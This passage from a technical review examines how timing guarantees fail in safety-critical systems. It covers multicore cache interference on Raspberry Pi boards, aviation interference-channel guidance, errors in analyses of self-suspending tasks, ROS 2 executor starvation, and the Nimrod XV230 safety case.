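On every processor except the Cortex-A7, the cores can produce more cache misses than the shared system can handle. The researchers then gave a victim program its own core and its own quarter of the shared cache, and its data fit in that quarter. Up to three other cores ran programs that read or wrote arrays twice the size of the whole cache. Almost all of the victim's requests were hits, yet its execution time rose by as much as 21 times. Most earlier research had assumed that a program with its own cache partition would have predictable access times.

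Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, found severe delays on simpler in-order cores, which these results had suggested were fairly safe. They tested the Raspberry Pi 3, which has four in-order Cortex-A53 cores. Their victim program repeatedly read an array that fitted in the shared cache. Three competing programs barely affected it when they read from main memory, but when they wrote to memory instead, the victim took up to 346 times as long. The reading and writing versions of the competing program differ in a single line of code, which either adds up the elements of an array or overwrites them.

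Bechtel and Yun also ran standard test programs as victims, with up to three writing programs on the other cores:

| Board and processor | Victim programs | Largest increase in execution time |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3, Cortex-A53 | Image processing | 81 times |
| Raspberry Pi 3, Cortex-A53 | General embedded tasks | 5.4 times |
| Odroid C2, Cortex-A53 | Image processing | 32 times |
| Odroid C2, Cortex-A53 | General embedded tasks | 3.9 times |
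| Odroid XU4, Cortex-A15 | Both kinds | 8 times |

The general embedded tasks suffered less because most of their data fitted in the private caches. Partitioning the Raspberry Pi 3's shared cache cut the array-reading victim's miss rate from 20.25% to 0.32%, but its slowdown stayed about the same. Seven of the eight standard programs slowed down more with partitioning than without it.

The writeback buffer probably causes the blocking. Each write that misses the cache causes two transfers, one to fetch the old data and another to store the modified data later. Bechtel and Yun simulated a chip with enough miss registers that it could never run out, and the cache still blocked. A larger writeback buffer reduced the blocking, while hardware that fetches data in advance made it worse. The Cortex-A53 fetches in advance more aggressively than the older Cortex-A7, which the writing programs hardly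 affected. The simulation is good evidence for this explanation, but it can't prove that the same thing happens inside the Raspberry Pi's chip.

A 346-fold delay is unlikely in normal driving, because the competing programs were built to do harm and ordinary software rarely writes to memory without a pause. But a timing guarantee that places no limits on the other programs has to cover this case too, and Bechtel and Yun point out that a car's computer might one day run apps downloaded from third parties.

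### A steering network under memory load

Bechtel, Yun and two colleagues had already seen the effect in a 1:24 scale model car, described in *DeepPicar* (2017). The car carried a webcam and a Raspberry Pi 3, which ran a neural network of nine layers and 250,000 parameters to turn each image into a steering angle. The network has the same design as the one in DAVE-2, Nvidia's full-sized experimental car. On the boards they compared, memory-heavy programs on other cores made the control loop take up to 11.6 times as long. Cache partitioning did not protect the network, but limiting the other programs' memory traffic did. If the warehouse robot's computing time grew by the same factor, from 0.2 s to 2.3 s, the robot would travel 4.6 m before its brakes acted, although its sensor has a range of only 2 m.

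Delays can also make results wrong. Bechtel and Yun (2023) studied a head-up display that must estimate a car's position as it moves. Under memory load, the estimated path departed significantly from the true one, even though they had partitioned the cache and given the display software real-time priority. They restored acceptable performance by changing how the programs were scheduled and limiting memory traffic from other cores and the graphics processor.

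*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes DeepPicar as still the reference study for neural-network driving on low-cost hardware. The newer vehicle carries two microcontrollers, and its steering network runs on a separate computer elsewhere. The network no longer competes for memory on an on-board computer, but the vehicle's designers have to account for the time data takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote computer.

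### The audit that aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators set out their concerns about multicore processors in a 2016 position paper, CAST-32A. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency turned it into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the US Federal Aviation Administration followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. Both documents describe one acceptable way to show that an aircraft system with several active cores is fit for approval.

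Their central idea is the interference channel, any property of the processor platform through which software on one core can disturb software on another. The company has to identify these channels, choose how to deal with each and verify that the method works. It also has to record the processor's configuration and protect the critical settings against accidental change, since switching on a feature such as advance fetching can alter the delays. Finally, it has to show that all the software finishes in time when run together in the final configuration. If the platform keeps programs robustly separated in memory and time, the company can test them individually.

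Engineers commonly measure these delays with stress programs. They list the components that the cores share and write a program to load each one as heavily as possible. They time the critical software alone, then again with the stress program running on one, two and more of the other cores. The processor's built-in event counters help them check that each stress program is loading the intended component. They then either remove the interference, for example by leaving the other cores switched off, or put a limit on the delay and include it in the timing analysis.

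The Kansas experiments used the same method, and the remedy that Bechtel and Yun developed is an example of limiting a channel. They extended MemGuard, a Linux module that gives each core a budget of memory traffic for each short interval, such as 1 ms, and holds the core back once it exceeds the budget. The original module counted all misses alike, but the new version has separate budgets for reads and writes, so engineers can restrict writes tightly without slowing most ordinary programs. When each competing core was limited to 100 MB of writes per second, the victim on the Raspberry Pi 3 took 1.34 times its normal time, down from 345 times. A limit of 50 MB per second reduced this to 1.2 times. These are the longest times observed with those particular competitors, so an engineer who uses them as upper limits still has to argue that nothing worse can happen.

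### Channels missing from the manual

Chip makers do not always document the small structures inside a cache, so a list of channels taken from a manual can be incomplete. An engineer who knew only about the miss registers would probably have stressed the Raspberry Pi 3 with programs that read memory, seen almost no delay and approved it. Tests with programs that wrote to memory revealed the problem before anyone could convincingly explain it.

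A stress program may also load the right channel without producing the worst case. Bechtel and Yun (2020) strengthened their earlier attacks in *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* by taking account of how the board maps addresses onto its memory chips. In 2021, other researchers described a development board on which interference from a source they called enigmatic made image-processing programs take up to ten times as long. In extreme cases, this interference could stall the whole group of cores indefinitely.

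Measurements can fill some of these gaps. Using their address-chain test, Valsan and colleagues measured a limit of 16 outstanding misses on the Nehalem processor, although the documented figure for its shared cache is 32. They suspect that main memory was the bottleneck. Testing the complete system can also expose an unlisted channel, but only if several programs happen to use it heavily at once during the test. Neither method can establish that the list of channels is complete.

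### How a timing figure enters a safety case

Safety cases often give a timing result as a single number with a citation. *Realistic Safety Cases for the Timing of Systems* (Graydon and Bate, 2013) examines how much such numbers can support. It reports that most developers use the longest execution time seen in testing, sometimes with a margin, as the input to a response-time analysis. The analysis is mathematically exact if three conditions hold: there are no overheads such as interrupts, no task affects another's running time, and the execution times are exact for the delivered system. Interference between cores violates the second condition, and measuring each task alone violates the third.

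Researchers can compensate for some false assumptions, but a typical safety case does not mention the issue, so a reader who doesn't already know about interference has no reason to ask about it. Graydon and Bate discuss a 1996 argument for an engine controller that cites the timing analysis as sufficient evidence because the tasks run in a predictable order. They found the same logic in later textbooks and industrial papers. The standards they reviewed did little to correct it. DO-178B, for aircraft software, requires developers to determine worst-case execution timing but does not specify which simplifying assumptions they may make.

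Their example, an anti-lock braking system, separates the argument about execution times from the argument about response times. For the first, engineers measured each task in isolation. The second can use those measurements only if it also shows that its allowance for overheads covers the difference. For most multicore processors, they knew of no way to support a tight limit with high confidence unless developers schedule every access to shared components in advance. Stress tests under the aviation guidance improve the evidence, but they still rely on measurement and an incomplete list of channels, so they do not fully overcome this objection.

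Run-time monitoring can offset some of the uncertainty. In the braking example, the anti-lock function should act within 50 ms of a wheel starting to lock. Graydon and Bate could not support that claim with enough confidence, so they added a looser claim that it acts within 200 ms. They supported this second claim with a monitor that detects a stalled task and restarts it. If that fails, the system can reset the processor, or switch itself off and turn on a warning light. At 30 m/s, a car travels 4.5 m in the extra 150 ms, so engineers have to show separately that the looser limit is safe.

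The 200 ms claim also depends on the assumption that restarting a task clears many of the errors that would make it late. That is plausible after a momentary hardware fault, but if another core is flooding the memory system, the restarted task still has to compete for memory access and may be late again. Similarly, Graydon and Bate say that resetting the processor is reasonable if only a hardware failure could have caused the delay, but may make matters worse if the timing tests were limited and occasional overruns are to be expected. Reviewers therefore need to know how good the timing analysis is before they can judge a monitor.

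### A tool that writes its assumptions into the argument

Some recent software produces these arguments automatically. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes a tool that designs multicore systems for processing streams of data such as images or audio. The tool chooses the cores, schedule and safety measures, then writes a safety argument for the result. One safety measure is a checker that looks for implausible outputs from the main function. If the checker has to catch random hardware faults in the core running the main function, the tool places the checker on a different core.

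A separate program checks the finished design. Every claim at the bottom of the argument must either cite a check that passed or remain marked as open, with a reason. In three generated arguments, 49% to 62% of these claims cited a check. Engineers still have to settle the rest, such as whether a checker would detect a bad output, and search for defeaters themselves.

Each argument also lists its assumptions, including that the execution times are sound upper limits and that the cores interfere only through the connection between them, not through shared memory, caches or input and output devices. The stated assumption about interference is false on a Raspberry Pi 3, and a reviewer who knows the board can spot the error. Placing a function and its checker on different cores may even add to the problem, because the two can then compete for the same cache and the schedule does not allow for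 this.

The model also leaves out several kinds of failure, including late outputs, missing outputs, temporary hardware faults and faults in the connection between cores. Most of the test designs use placeholder execution times, with each checker taking 30% as long as the function it checks. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki acknowledge these limits and measured how much two of their communication assumptions matter. On two test designs, treating data transfers as safety functions raised the cost by 57% and 86%. Sending the checkers' messages over the shared bus instead of a dedicated link lengthened the shortest possible processing cycle by 19% and 11%. The same kind of experiment with cache interference would show how much the results depend on that assumption.

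They also tested the checking program on 421 deliberately corrupted designs. The first version missed 230 of them because it took execution times and other details from the designs it was checking, and the tool wrote a safety argument for each of those 230. The current version recalculates those details and rejects all 421. However, it takes the execution times from a table that the user supplies, so times measured with the other cores idle would pass every check.

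## Timing of driving software: waiting for graphics processors, and the ROS 2 scheduler

Driving software often has to wait for a graphics processor (GPU) or similar hardware, called an accelerator. To find pedestrians in a camera image, for example, a program typically prepares the image on an ordinary processor core, sends it to a GPU that runs a neural network, and waits for the result. The core is free for other work during this wait, so the wait is a different problem from the slowdown that shared memory causes.

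Many robots and self-driving cars also use ROS 2, a software layer with its own rules for choosing what to run next. Researchers have published timing analyses for both waiting on graphics processors and ROS 2 scheduling, but some of these accept systems that can miss their deadlines.

### Why a pause is not an ordinary delay

Classical timing analysis goes back to a 1973 paper by Liu and Layland and assumes that a task never suspends itself. Under that assumption, a low-priority task waits longest when all higher-priority tasks become ready at the same time it does.

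*Many suspensions, many problems* (Chen, Nelissen and colleagues, 2019) shows with two tasks that pauses break this rule. The urgent task needs 3 ms of computing every 5 ms, and the other needs 2 ms every 7 ms. Without pauses, the second task always finishes within 5 ms. But if the urgent task pauses for 2 ms before computing, its work is delayed until directly before the work of its next instance. Together, the two instances take up 6 ms of the second task's 7 ms window, so the second task misses its deadline.

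A safe remedy is to count the pause as computing time, but this wastes capacity because the core is free during the pause. In one of the review's examples, it raises the apparent load to 107%, although every task meets its deadline.

Several researchers tried something less wasteful. They treated the pause as jitter, the same kind of lateness that J represents in the CAN equations:

R = C + S + Σ ⌈(R + Sᵢ) / Tᵢ⌉ · Cᵢ

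C is now a task's computing time and S is its longest total pause. The sum again covers the more urgent tasks.

Chen and his co-authors refute this formula with a counterexample of three tasks. Suppose the tasks run in a car, their times are in milliseconds, and the least urgent one has a deadline of 15 ms.

| Task | Priority | Computing time | Longest total pause | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
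| Sensor | highest | 1 ms | none | 2 ms |
| Camera | middle | 5 ms | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Warning | lowest | 1 ms | none | very long |

For the warning task, the formula settles at 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 ms, with six runs of the sensor task and one of the camera task. The test accepts it. But the following can happen:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 ms | The sensor task runs in every other millisecond. In each gap, the camera task computes for an instant and then pauses for the GPU. |
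| 10 ms | The warning task becomes ready. |
| 10–20 ms | The camera task has used up its pauses but has nearly all its computing left, which fills the gaps. |
| 20–30 ms | The next camera image arrives. This time the task doesn't pause, and it fills the gaps again. |
| 31–32 ms | The warning task gets the core and finishes. |

The warning task takes almost 22 ms and misses its deadline by nearly 7 ms. The camera task paused for only 5 ms in total, but the sensor task delayed it by another 10 ms, so its computing could be delayed by 15 ms. The formula should therefore use Rᵢ − Cᵢ instead of Sᵢ, where Rᵢ is the worst-case response time of the more urgent task. For the camera task this is 20 − 5 = 15 ms. The formula then counts two camera runs and gives 22 ms, so the test rejects the warning task. Engineers who don't yet know Rᵢ can replace it with the deadline Dᵢ, provided the more urgent task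 always meets that deadline.

This is a reasoning error, like the one in the CAN analysis. The model included the pauses, and nobody had to examine a GPU to find the mistake. Applying the 1973 analysis to a program that waits for a GPU is a different mistake, because such a program violates an assumption of the analysis. Even the corrected formula needs a figure for the longest pause, which depends on what else is using the GPU.

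### Twelve papers with the same wrong term

Chen and colleagues trace the error to a misreading. In 1993, Audsley and others had explained that postponed work produces jitter, which an analysis must include. A 1994 paper by Ming assumed without proof that the jitter equals the pause. Kim and others adopted the assumption in 1995. In 2009, Lakshmanan, de Niz and Rajkumar built it into an analysis of tasks on different cores that wait for each other to release shared data, and seven later papers reused their formula. Audsley and Bletsas independently arrived at the same term in two 2004 papers.

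That brings the number of papers with the same wrong term to twelve. The review lists 18 flawed papers in all, including one whose mistakes are unrelated to pauses. Several of its thirteen authors, including Audsley, Bletsas, de Niz and Rajkumar, had written some of the flawed papers. The seven papers that reused the 2009 formula are easy to repair because replacing the term leaves their own contributions intact.

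In 2015, Nelissen and others used counterexamples to disprove a 2010 claim about when a pausing task has its longest response time. But the same paper introduced an unsound method, which gives 31 time units for a task that can take 36. They published a correction in 2017.

A result published without a proof can still be correct. Jane Liu's textbook *Real-Time Systems* (2000) gave another test for tasks that pause, but didn't prove it. For each more urgent task, the test adds the smaller of its computing time and its pause. Chen, Huang and Nelissen proved the test sound in *A Note on Modeling Self-Suspending Time as Blocking Time in Real-Time Systems* (2016). The test gives 32 ms for the warning task, which is pessimistic but safe. The 2019 review could not settle two other results, whose proofs remained incomplete.

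### How ROS 2 chooses what to run

Despite its name, the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) is middleware, software that sits between the operating system and the robot's own programs and carries messages among those programs. ROS 2 came out in 2017, and Autoware, the most widely used open-source system for driving a car, runs on it. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on ROS 2's timing.

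Developers divide a ROS 2 program into callbacks, which are functions that run in response to events such as a timer expiring or a message arriving from a camera. Two schedulers decide when a callback runs. The operating system shares the cores among threads, and inside each thread a part of ROS 2 called the executor picks the next callback.

The default executor uses one thread. It collects the callbacks that are ready into a wait set, with at most one instance of each, and runs them one at a time, without interruption. Timers run first, then message callbacks, then the rest, and callbacks of the same type run in the order in which the program created them. The executor checks for new work only when the set is empty, at a moment researchers call a polling point.

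Suppose a wait set contains four callbacks that take 10 ms each, and the highest-priority timer expires just after the polling point. Its callback has to wait 40 ms, whereas the highest-priority message on an ideal CAN bus waits for at most one other message. If the timer expires twice during those 40 ms, its callback still runs only once. Classical analysis does not account for this, because it assumes that every instance of a task runs.

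### The first analysis, and code that changed

Daniel Casini and three colleagues published the first response-time analysis of ROS 2 in 2019. According to the survey, nobody had described the executor's algorithm before, and the official documentation now draws on their account. They represented a robot's software as a graph of callbacks that trigger one another, from sensors to motors. An engineer has to supply three kinds of figure:

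- the least processor time that the operating system gives each executor in an interval of any length
- the greatest number of times that outside events can trigger a callback in such an interval
- the worst-case execution time of each callback

The analysis calculates how often each callback can trigger the next. For each callback, it then searches a stretch of continuous work for the instance that waits longest, and adds up these response times along the chain. All three inputs contain environment assumptions. For instance, the execution times depend on how the other cores use shared memory.

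The 2019 model accounted for how polling delays urgent callbacks, but not for how it protects other callbacks from being overtaken repeatedly by newly arrived work once they are in the wait set. Blass, Casini and others included this protection in 2021 and obtained more accurate limits on response times.

ROS 2 also changed between versions. Up to and including the Dashing version, timers did not have to wait for a polling point. In the example above, the urgent timer would have waited at most 10 ms under Dashing, but under Foxy, released in 2020, it waits 40 ms. An analysis that was right for Dashing can therefore underestimate delays after an upgrade, even if the robot's own code hasn't changed. Casini and colleagues cite experiments that exposed these delays by running different versions. They also report that a later version, Jazzy, moves towards serving callbacks in order of arrival,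 but they don't know whether this will last.

The executor version is an environment assumption. If a timing report lists Dashing but the robot runs Foxy, the stated assumption is false. If the report lists only "ROS 2", it leaves out the executor version.

### A callback that may never run

ROS 2 also has a multi-threaded executor, which can run callbacks in parallel. To stop two callbacks from changing the same data at once, developers put them in a mutually exclusive group, and the executor runs only one callback from the group at a time. Callbacks in the same node, the basic building block of a ROS 2 program, share such a group by default.

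Jiang and others published the first analysis of the ROS 2 multi-threaded executor in 2022. Sobhani, Choi and Kim (2023) published another in *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors*, and explained why the latest analysis for one thread does not apply to several. Teper, Kuhse and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Thread Carefully* that the multi-threaded executor can starve a callback, meaning that the callback is ready but never runs.

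In an invented example, timers A and B are in the same mutually exclusive group, and A has priority. Each callback takes 12 ms and comes due every 10 ms. The executor has two threads.

1. At time zero, both callbacks are in the wait set, and the first thread starts A.
2. The second thread finds B but can't run it, because A is using the group. It waits for new work.
3. At 10 ms, A comes due again. The second thread refills the wait set, which now contains a new instance of A as well as B.
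4. At 12 ms, the first thread finishes A. It looks in the set and picks A again.

The same thing happens on every later round, so B never runs. The two timers need more time than is available, but B would still run without the added thread. The single-threaded executor empties the wait set before refilling it, so it would skip some instances and alternate between A and B.

According to the survey, Teper and colleagues identified several configurations that lead to starvation, including cases that both earlier analyses had missed. No finite response-time bound is safe for a callback that may never run. They also proposed a change that stops higher-priority callbacks in a group from re-entering the wait set ahead of those already waiting, and showed by proof and experiment that it prevents starvation. Users had already reported the problem on GitHub, according to *Multi-Threaded Executor Task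 Starvation Fix*, a forum post announcing the repair.

This failure could be a false assumption or a reasoning error. It is a false assumption about the executor if the analyst's model leaves out the early refilling of the wait set, and a reasoning error if the model includes the refilling but the analyst overlooks its possible consequences. Jiang and others had noticed that the refilling could repeatedly postpone a low-priority callback, so at least their case looks more like a reasoning error.

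Researchers have found other defects by studying the code closely enough to model it. Wu and others analysed a ROS 2 rule for combining the latest messages from several sensors, and found that it could delay results without limit in some situations. Other researchers use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach and prints the steps that lead to a failure. They have built separate models for the old and new treatment of timers, so a developer can check the version the robot uses.

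### What current models of driving software lack

The survey compares twelve methods for analysing or verifying ROS 2 executors. Seven leave out the delays in the Data Distribution Service (DDS), the software that usually carries messages between ROS 2 programs, and four leave out the operating system's scheduler. Most research on ROS 2 timing also omits accelerators.

ROS 2 doesn't manage GPUs either. Each program sends its work to the GPU without coordinating with the others, and in a 2025 study of a drone this led to missed deadlines. In one test, sending all requests through a server that handles urgent ones first cut the delay in critical chains by up to 91%. Without some such control, an engineer has little basis for estimating the longest pause, which the analysis of pausing tasks requires.

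Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe two further mismatches between timing models and the software, both of which anyone can find by reading the software and its interfaces. Timing models generally assume that a task delivers its result when it finishes, but a ROS 2 callback can send a message at any point while it runs. The next callback may then start on another core before the first has finished, which violates the order of events in the model. DDS also runs its own threads, which compete for the same cores but don't appear in the scheduling model. An analysis that ignores those threads assumes, without stating it, that they take no significant time.

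They also argue more broadly that existing models each cover only part of what a car needs. In the version of Autoware they examine, the part that works out the car's position has a 20 ms deadline, a 100 ms timer drives object detection, and a 30 ms timer drives the controls. The scheduler handles single callbacks, but safety depends on the whole path from sensor to steering, how old the data is, and whether images from different sensors show the same moment. Computing times vary with the number of objects in view, so a single worst-case figure is either very pessimistic or hard to trust.

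Yano and Azumi conclude that rare missed deadlines can't be ruled out, and that the car must be able to make an emergency stop when one occurs. The software must therefore detect an approaching miss early enough to act, but not so early that it keeps stopping the car unnecessarily. The emergency functions must also run on time. Autoware keeps copies of them on both the main computer and a backup. If overload on the main computer causes the miss, the copies there may also be late unless the operating system reserves processor time for them.

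Tracing tools show what a running system does. The tool ros2_tracing records events such as when a message is sent or a callback starts, and adds less than 15% to the average message delay. Another tool, CARET, also detects messages that never reach their destination. But results from one system may not apply to another. One group gave message callbacks priority over timers, along with other changes, and reduced delays from sensor to output by up to 40%. Another group traced Autoware in a simulation and found that giving messages priority increased the delay.

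### A model compared with a running system

Tokariev, Ayari and Deantoni (2026) compared predicted and measured reaction times, from a sensor signal to the resulting action, in *Predictable Modelling and Analysis of Software-defined Vehicle Implementations*. They built a cruise control from nine software components, with simulated sensors and actuators. The components communicated through Eclipse Kuksa, a message system for vehicles, rather than ROS 2. The average reaction time was about 40 ms. They applied the same calculation to traces from the model and from the running software, first under normal conditions and then with extra programs loading the message system.

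| | Normal conditions | Extra load |
|---|---|---|
| Share of measured reaction times outside the model's range | 0.31% | 0% |
| Overlap between predicted and measured distributions (1 = identical) | 0.862 | 0.899 |

They conclude that the model is representative and conservative, but by their own definition a model is strictly conservative only if nothing falls outside its range. A share of 0.31% is about one reaction in 320, so a cruise control that reacted ten times a second would leave the predicted range about twice a minute, though perhaps only by a little. The share of zero under extra load applies only to the recorded runs, and a longer test might have produced a slower reaction.

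The comparison is also a weaker test of the model than it appears, because Tokariev and colleagues had already measured how much the timing varied in the running system and put those measurements into the model, separately for each load. The results show that the model can reproduce a system's delays after calibration, but not that it could have predicted them. For example, the basic model leaves out communication delays between components, and calibration may hide this omission by compensating for it. The researchers hope to develop a second model that predicts timing variation from the load on the message system. Engineers could then calibrate it under light load and check its predictions against measurements under heavy load.

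## Nimrod XV230: a safety case that missed the fire that destroyed the aircraft

It took a fatal accident to expose the flaws in the Nimrod's safety case, whereas researchers found those in the CAN equations and the ROS 2 analyses by studying models and code. The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, since 1969.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting ground forces over southern Afghanistan when it took on 22,000 lb of fuel from a Tristar tanker. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from the elevator bay almost simultaneously about 90 seconds later. They headed for Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft broke up about six minutes after the first warning, and all 14 people on board died.

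A military Board of Inquiry spent seven months investigating the physical cause. The government then appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to examine the wider causes. One of these was a safety case, completed 18 months before the accident, which had found the aircraft safe to fly. Haddon-Cave published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary.

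### How fuel reached a hot pipe

The fire started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment where the right wing joins the fuselage. The bay contained fuel pipes and the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* explains that the duct passed through the bottom of the bay, where spilled fuel could pool. The duct could reach 400 degrees, according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. It was insulated, but the Board thought that fuel had probably got through a gap between two types of insulation (Wired-Gov, 2007).

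Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. The source of the fuel is less certain, because enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The Board thought the fuel could have come from an overflow during refuelling or from a leaking pipe or coupling. Haddon-Cave, who had evidence the Board had not seen, judged an overflow most likely. The Society of Petroleum Engineers describes the route the overflow would have taken, out of the No. 1 tank through a relief valve and back along the aircraft into the bay.

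Engineers had brought the heat and the fuel together in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot ductwork in about 1979 to supply an extra air-conditioning unit, the supplementary conditioning pack (SCP). The RAF first equipped Nimrods for in-flight refuelling in 1982, for the Falklands War, and British Aerospace made the modification permanent in about 1989. The duct had therefore been in the bay for over a decade before the RAF introduced in-flight refuelling, the most likely source of the fuel.

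### Four years of work on the safety case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case had begun in April 2001. It finished in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third and accepted BAE's work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

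A fuel pipe and a hot-air duct belong to different systems, so an engineer who reviews an aircraft system by system can find both in good order and miss the danger of putting them side by side. In a zonal hazard analysis, engineers examine the aircraft compartment by compartment and must ask what could leak in each one, what could ignite it and what else a fire there would damage. Later British guidance from AAPWG, a working group on ageing aircraft, advises that an aircraft that has been in service for some time will probably need such an analysis from nose to tail. It also warns that following the usual industry standard may not be enough to describe the risks fully.

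When BAE handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards on its list were still "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% were "Unclassified", meaning they had no assigned level of risk. Some hazards were in both groups. Many entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

### What happened to hazard H73

BAE's engineers listed the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot cross-feed and SCP ductwork as Hazard H73, one of the hazards they left open and unclassified. The open status at least showed later readers that work remained. The project team removed that warning when it dealt with the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the team's basis for these decisions "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

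The decision depended on the hazard's probability rating. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the analysis had rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". Army Technology reports that he admitted it deserved a higher rating, which would have called for further action. A news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates the rating to a meeting in August 2004. That date is hard to reconcile with the review's account, in which BAE handed over H73 unclassified and the project team settled it later. In either case, the entry no longer prompted anyone to change the aircraft.

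The bay had no system for detecting or putting out a fire, and the crew could not get to it in flight. Both facts should have affected the assessment, but Haddon-Cave says the safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression at all. This omission matters even if a fire is improbable, because a fire that the crew can put out is a much smaller risk than one they cannot reach.

Refuelling could also put fuel into the dry bay. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident British Aerospace Nimrod MR.2 XV230, Saturday 2 September 2006* reports the Board's finding that the ministry had not identified the full implications of successive changes to the fuel system and procedures when it formally adopted in-flight refuelling. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have identified the danger. An estimate that counts only leaking pipes and couplings is valid only if fuel spilled elsewhere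 in the aircraft cannot reach the bay, an assumption that was left unstated. If Haddon-Cave is right about the overflow, that assumption excluded the most likely cause of the fire.

There may have been a third mistake, but the evidence for it is weak. An anonymous contributor to another forum thread, *Nimrod Information*, wrote that the person who drafted the safety case had spotted the hazard but believed that the pipes were cold in flight. The cross-feed duct existed partly to restart engines in the air, which should have ruled that out. Anyone who flew or serviced Nimrods could have quickly corrected such a belief, but BAE and the project team had not involved the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed.

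### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread, unexamined belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If that were true, closing an open hazard would be little more than paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the task became what Haddon-Cave called "archaeological". Engineers dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways it was unsafe.

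A long record is real evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose that fires of a certain kind occur at a constant rate of λ per flying hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P = e^(−λn)

which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. An analyst who has seen no such fire can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. Take an invented fleet that has flown 300,000 hours without one. Its record is compatible with a rate of one fire per 100,000 hours, and if the fleet flies 10,000 hours a year, that could mean losing an aircraft every ten years.

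The calculation also treats thirty years of safe flying as evidence about later flights, which assumes that the aircraft and its use stay the same, but both changed. Flights before 1982 provide no evidence about the risks of refuelling in the air. From the late 1990s the RAF used its Nimrods more heavily, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the airframes aged and the ministry kept postponing their retirement. Had the replacement aircraft arrived on time, XV230 would probably have been out of service by 2006. The organisation that looked after it was changing too. An internal report warned in 1998 that resources were shrinking while the old aircraft needed more support, but the ministry's logistics organisation then set out to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

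The record also contained warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and people had become used to it. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, the SCP duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### Why three organisations missed it

On paper, the safety case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser. The executive summary criticises all three.

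| Organisation | Part in the safety case | Main failings |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Carried out the first two phases | Rushed the work, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open and unclassified |
| Nimrod Integrated Project Team | Accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase | Put a relatively junior person in charge without proper supervision, and did not read BAE's reports carefully |
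| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Sent a poorly briefed representative to the main handover meeting, and signed off BAE's reports without reading any of them |

Suppose that each of three reviewers misses a given error one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if they work independently, but one time in ten if the second and third simply trust the first. The Nimrod's reviewers were much closer to the trusting case. Haddon-Cave recalls that the "completed" safety case was handed over and approved during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

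The Nimrod safety case is unusual because omissions normally leave no trace in the document, but this one had entries marked "Open". A reader would have known that the work was incomplete just by counting them. Rushby treats the case as malpractice, essentially a failure to disclose known hazards, and sets it aside when discussing how to evaluate assurance cases written in good faith. That seems right for H73, but less so for the refuelling risk, which BAE could not have concealed if nobody had identified it.

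### What the inquiries did differently

The Board started from the fire and worked backwards to possible sources of fuel and ignition. This led it to examine how fuel and hot air interacted in one compartment, a question the safety case had not answered properly. The British air accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

Haddon-Cave reviewed three decades of design, maintenance and operation. The design history showed when each factor that contributed to the fire was introduced into the bay. The earlier leaks and the ruptured duct on XV227 showed that neither fuel nor hot air could be relied on to stay contained. BAE and the ministry could have used nearly all of this material in 2004, except the evidence about XV230 itself.

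The inquiries also knew which compartment to examine, so their success doesn't prove that the same effort, spread over a whole aircraft, would have singled out this hazard. But BAE's engineers had already singled it out, which makes hindsight a weaker excuse than usual for the safety case's failure.

### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the fault lies partly in safety cases themselves. She argued against making them a basis for regulation in the United States in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and summarised her reasons in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), so engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons for thinking it is.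 Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias, and that prescriptive rules based on past experience would work better than judging each argument on its merits.

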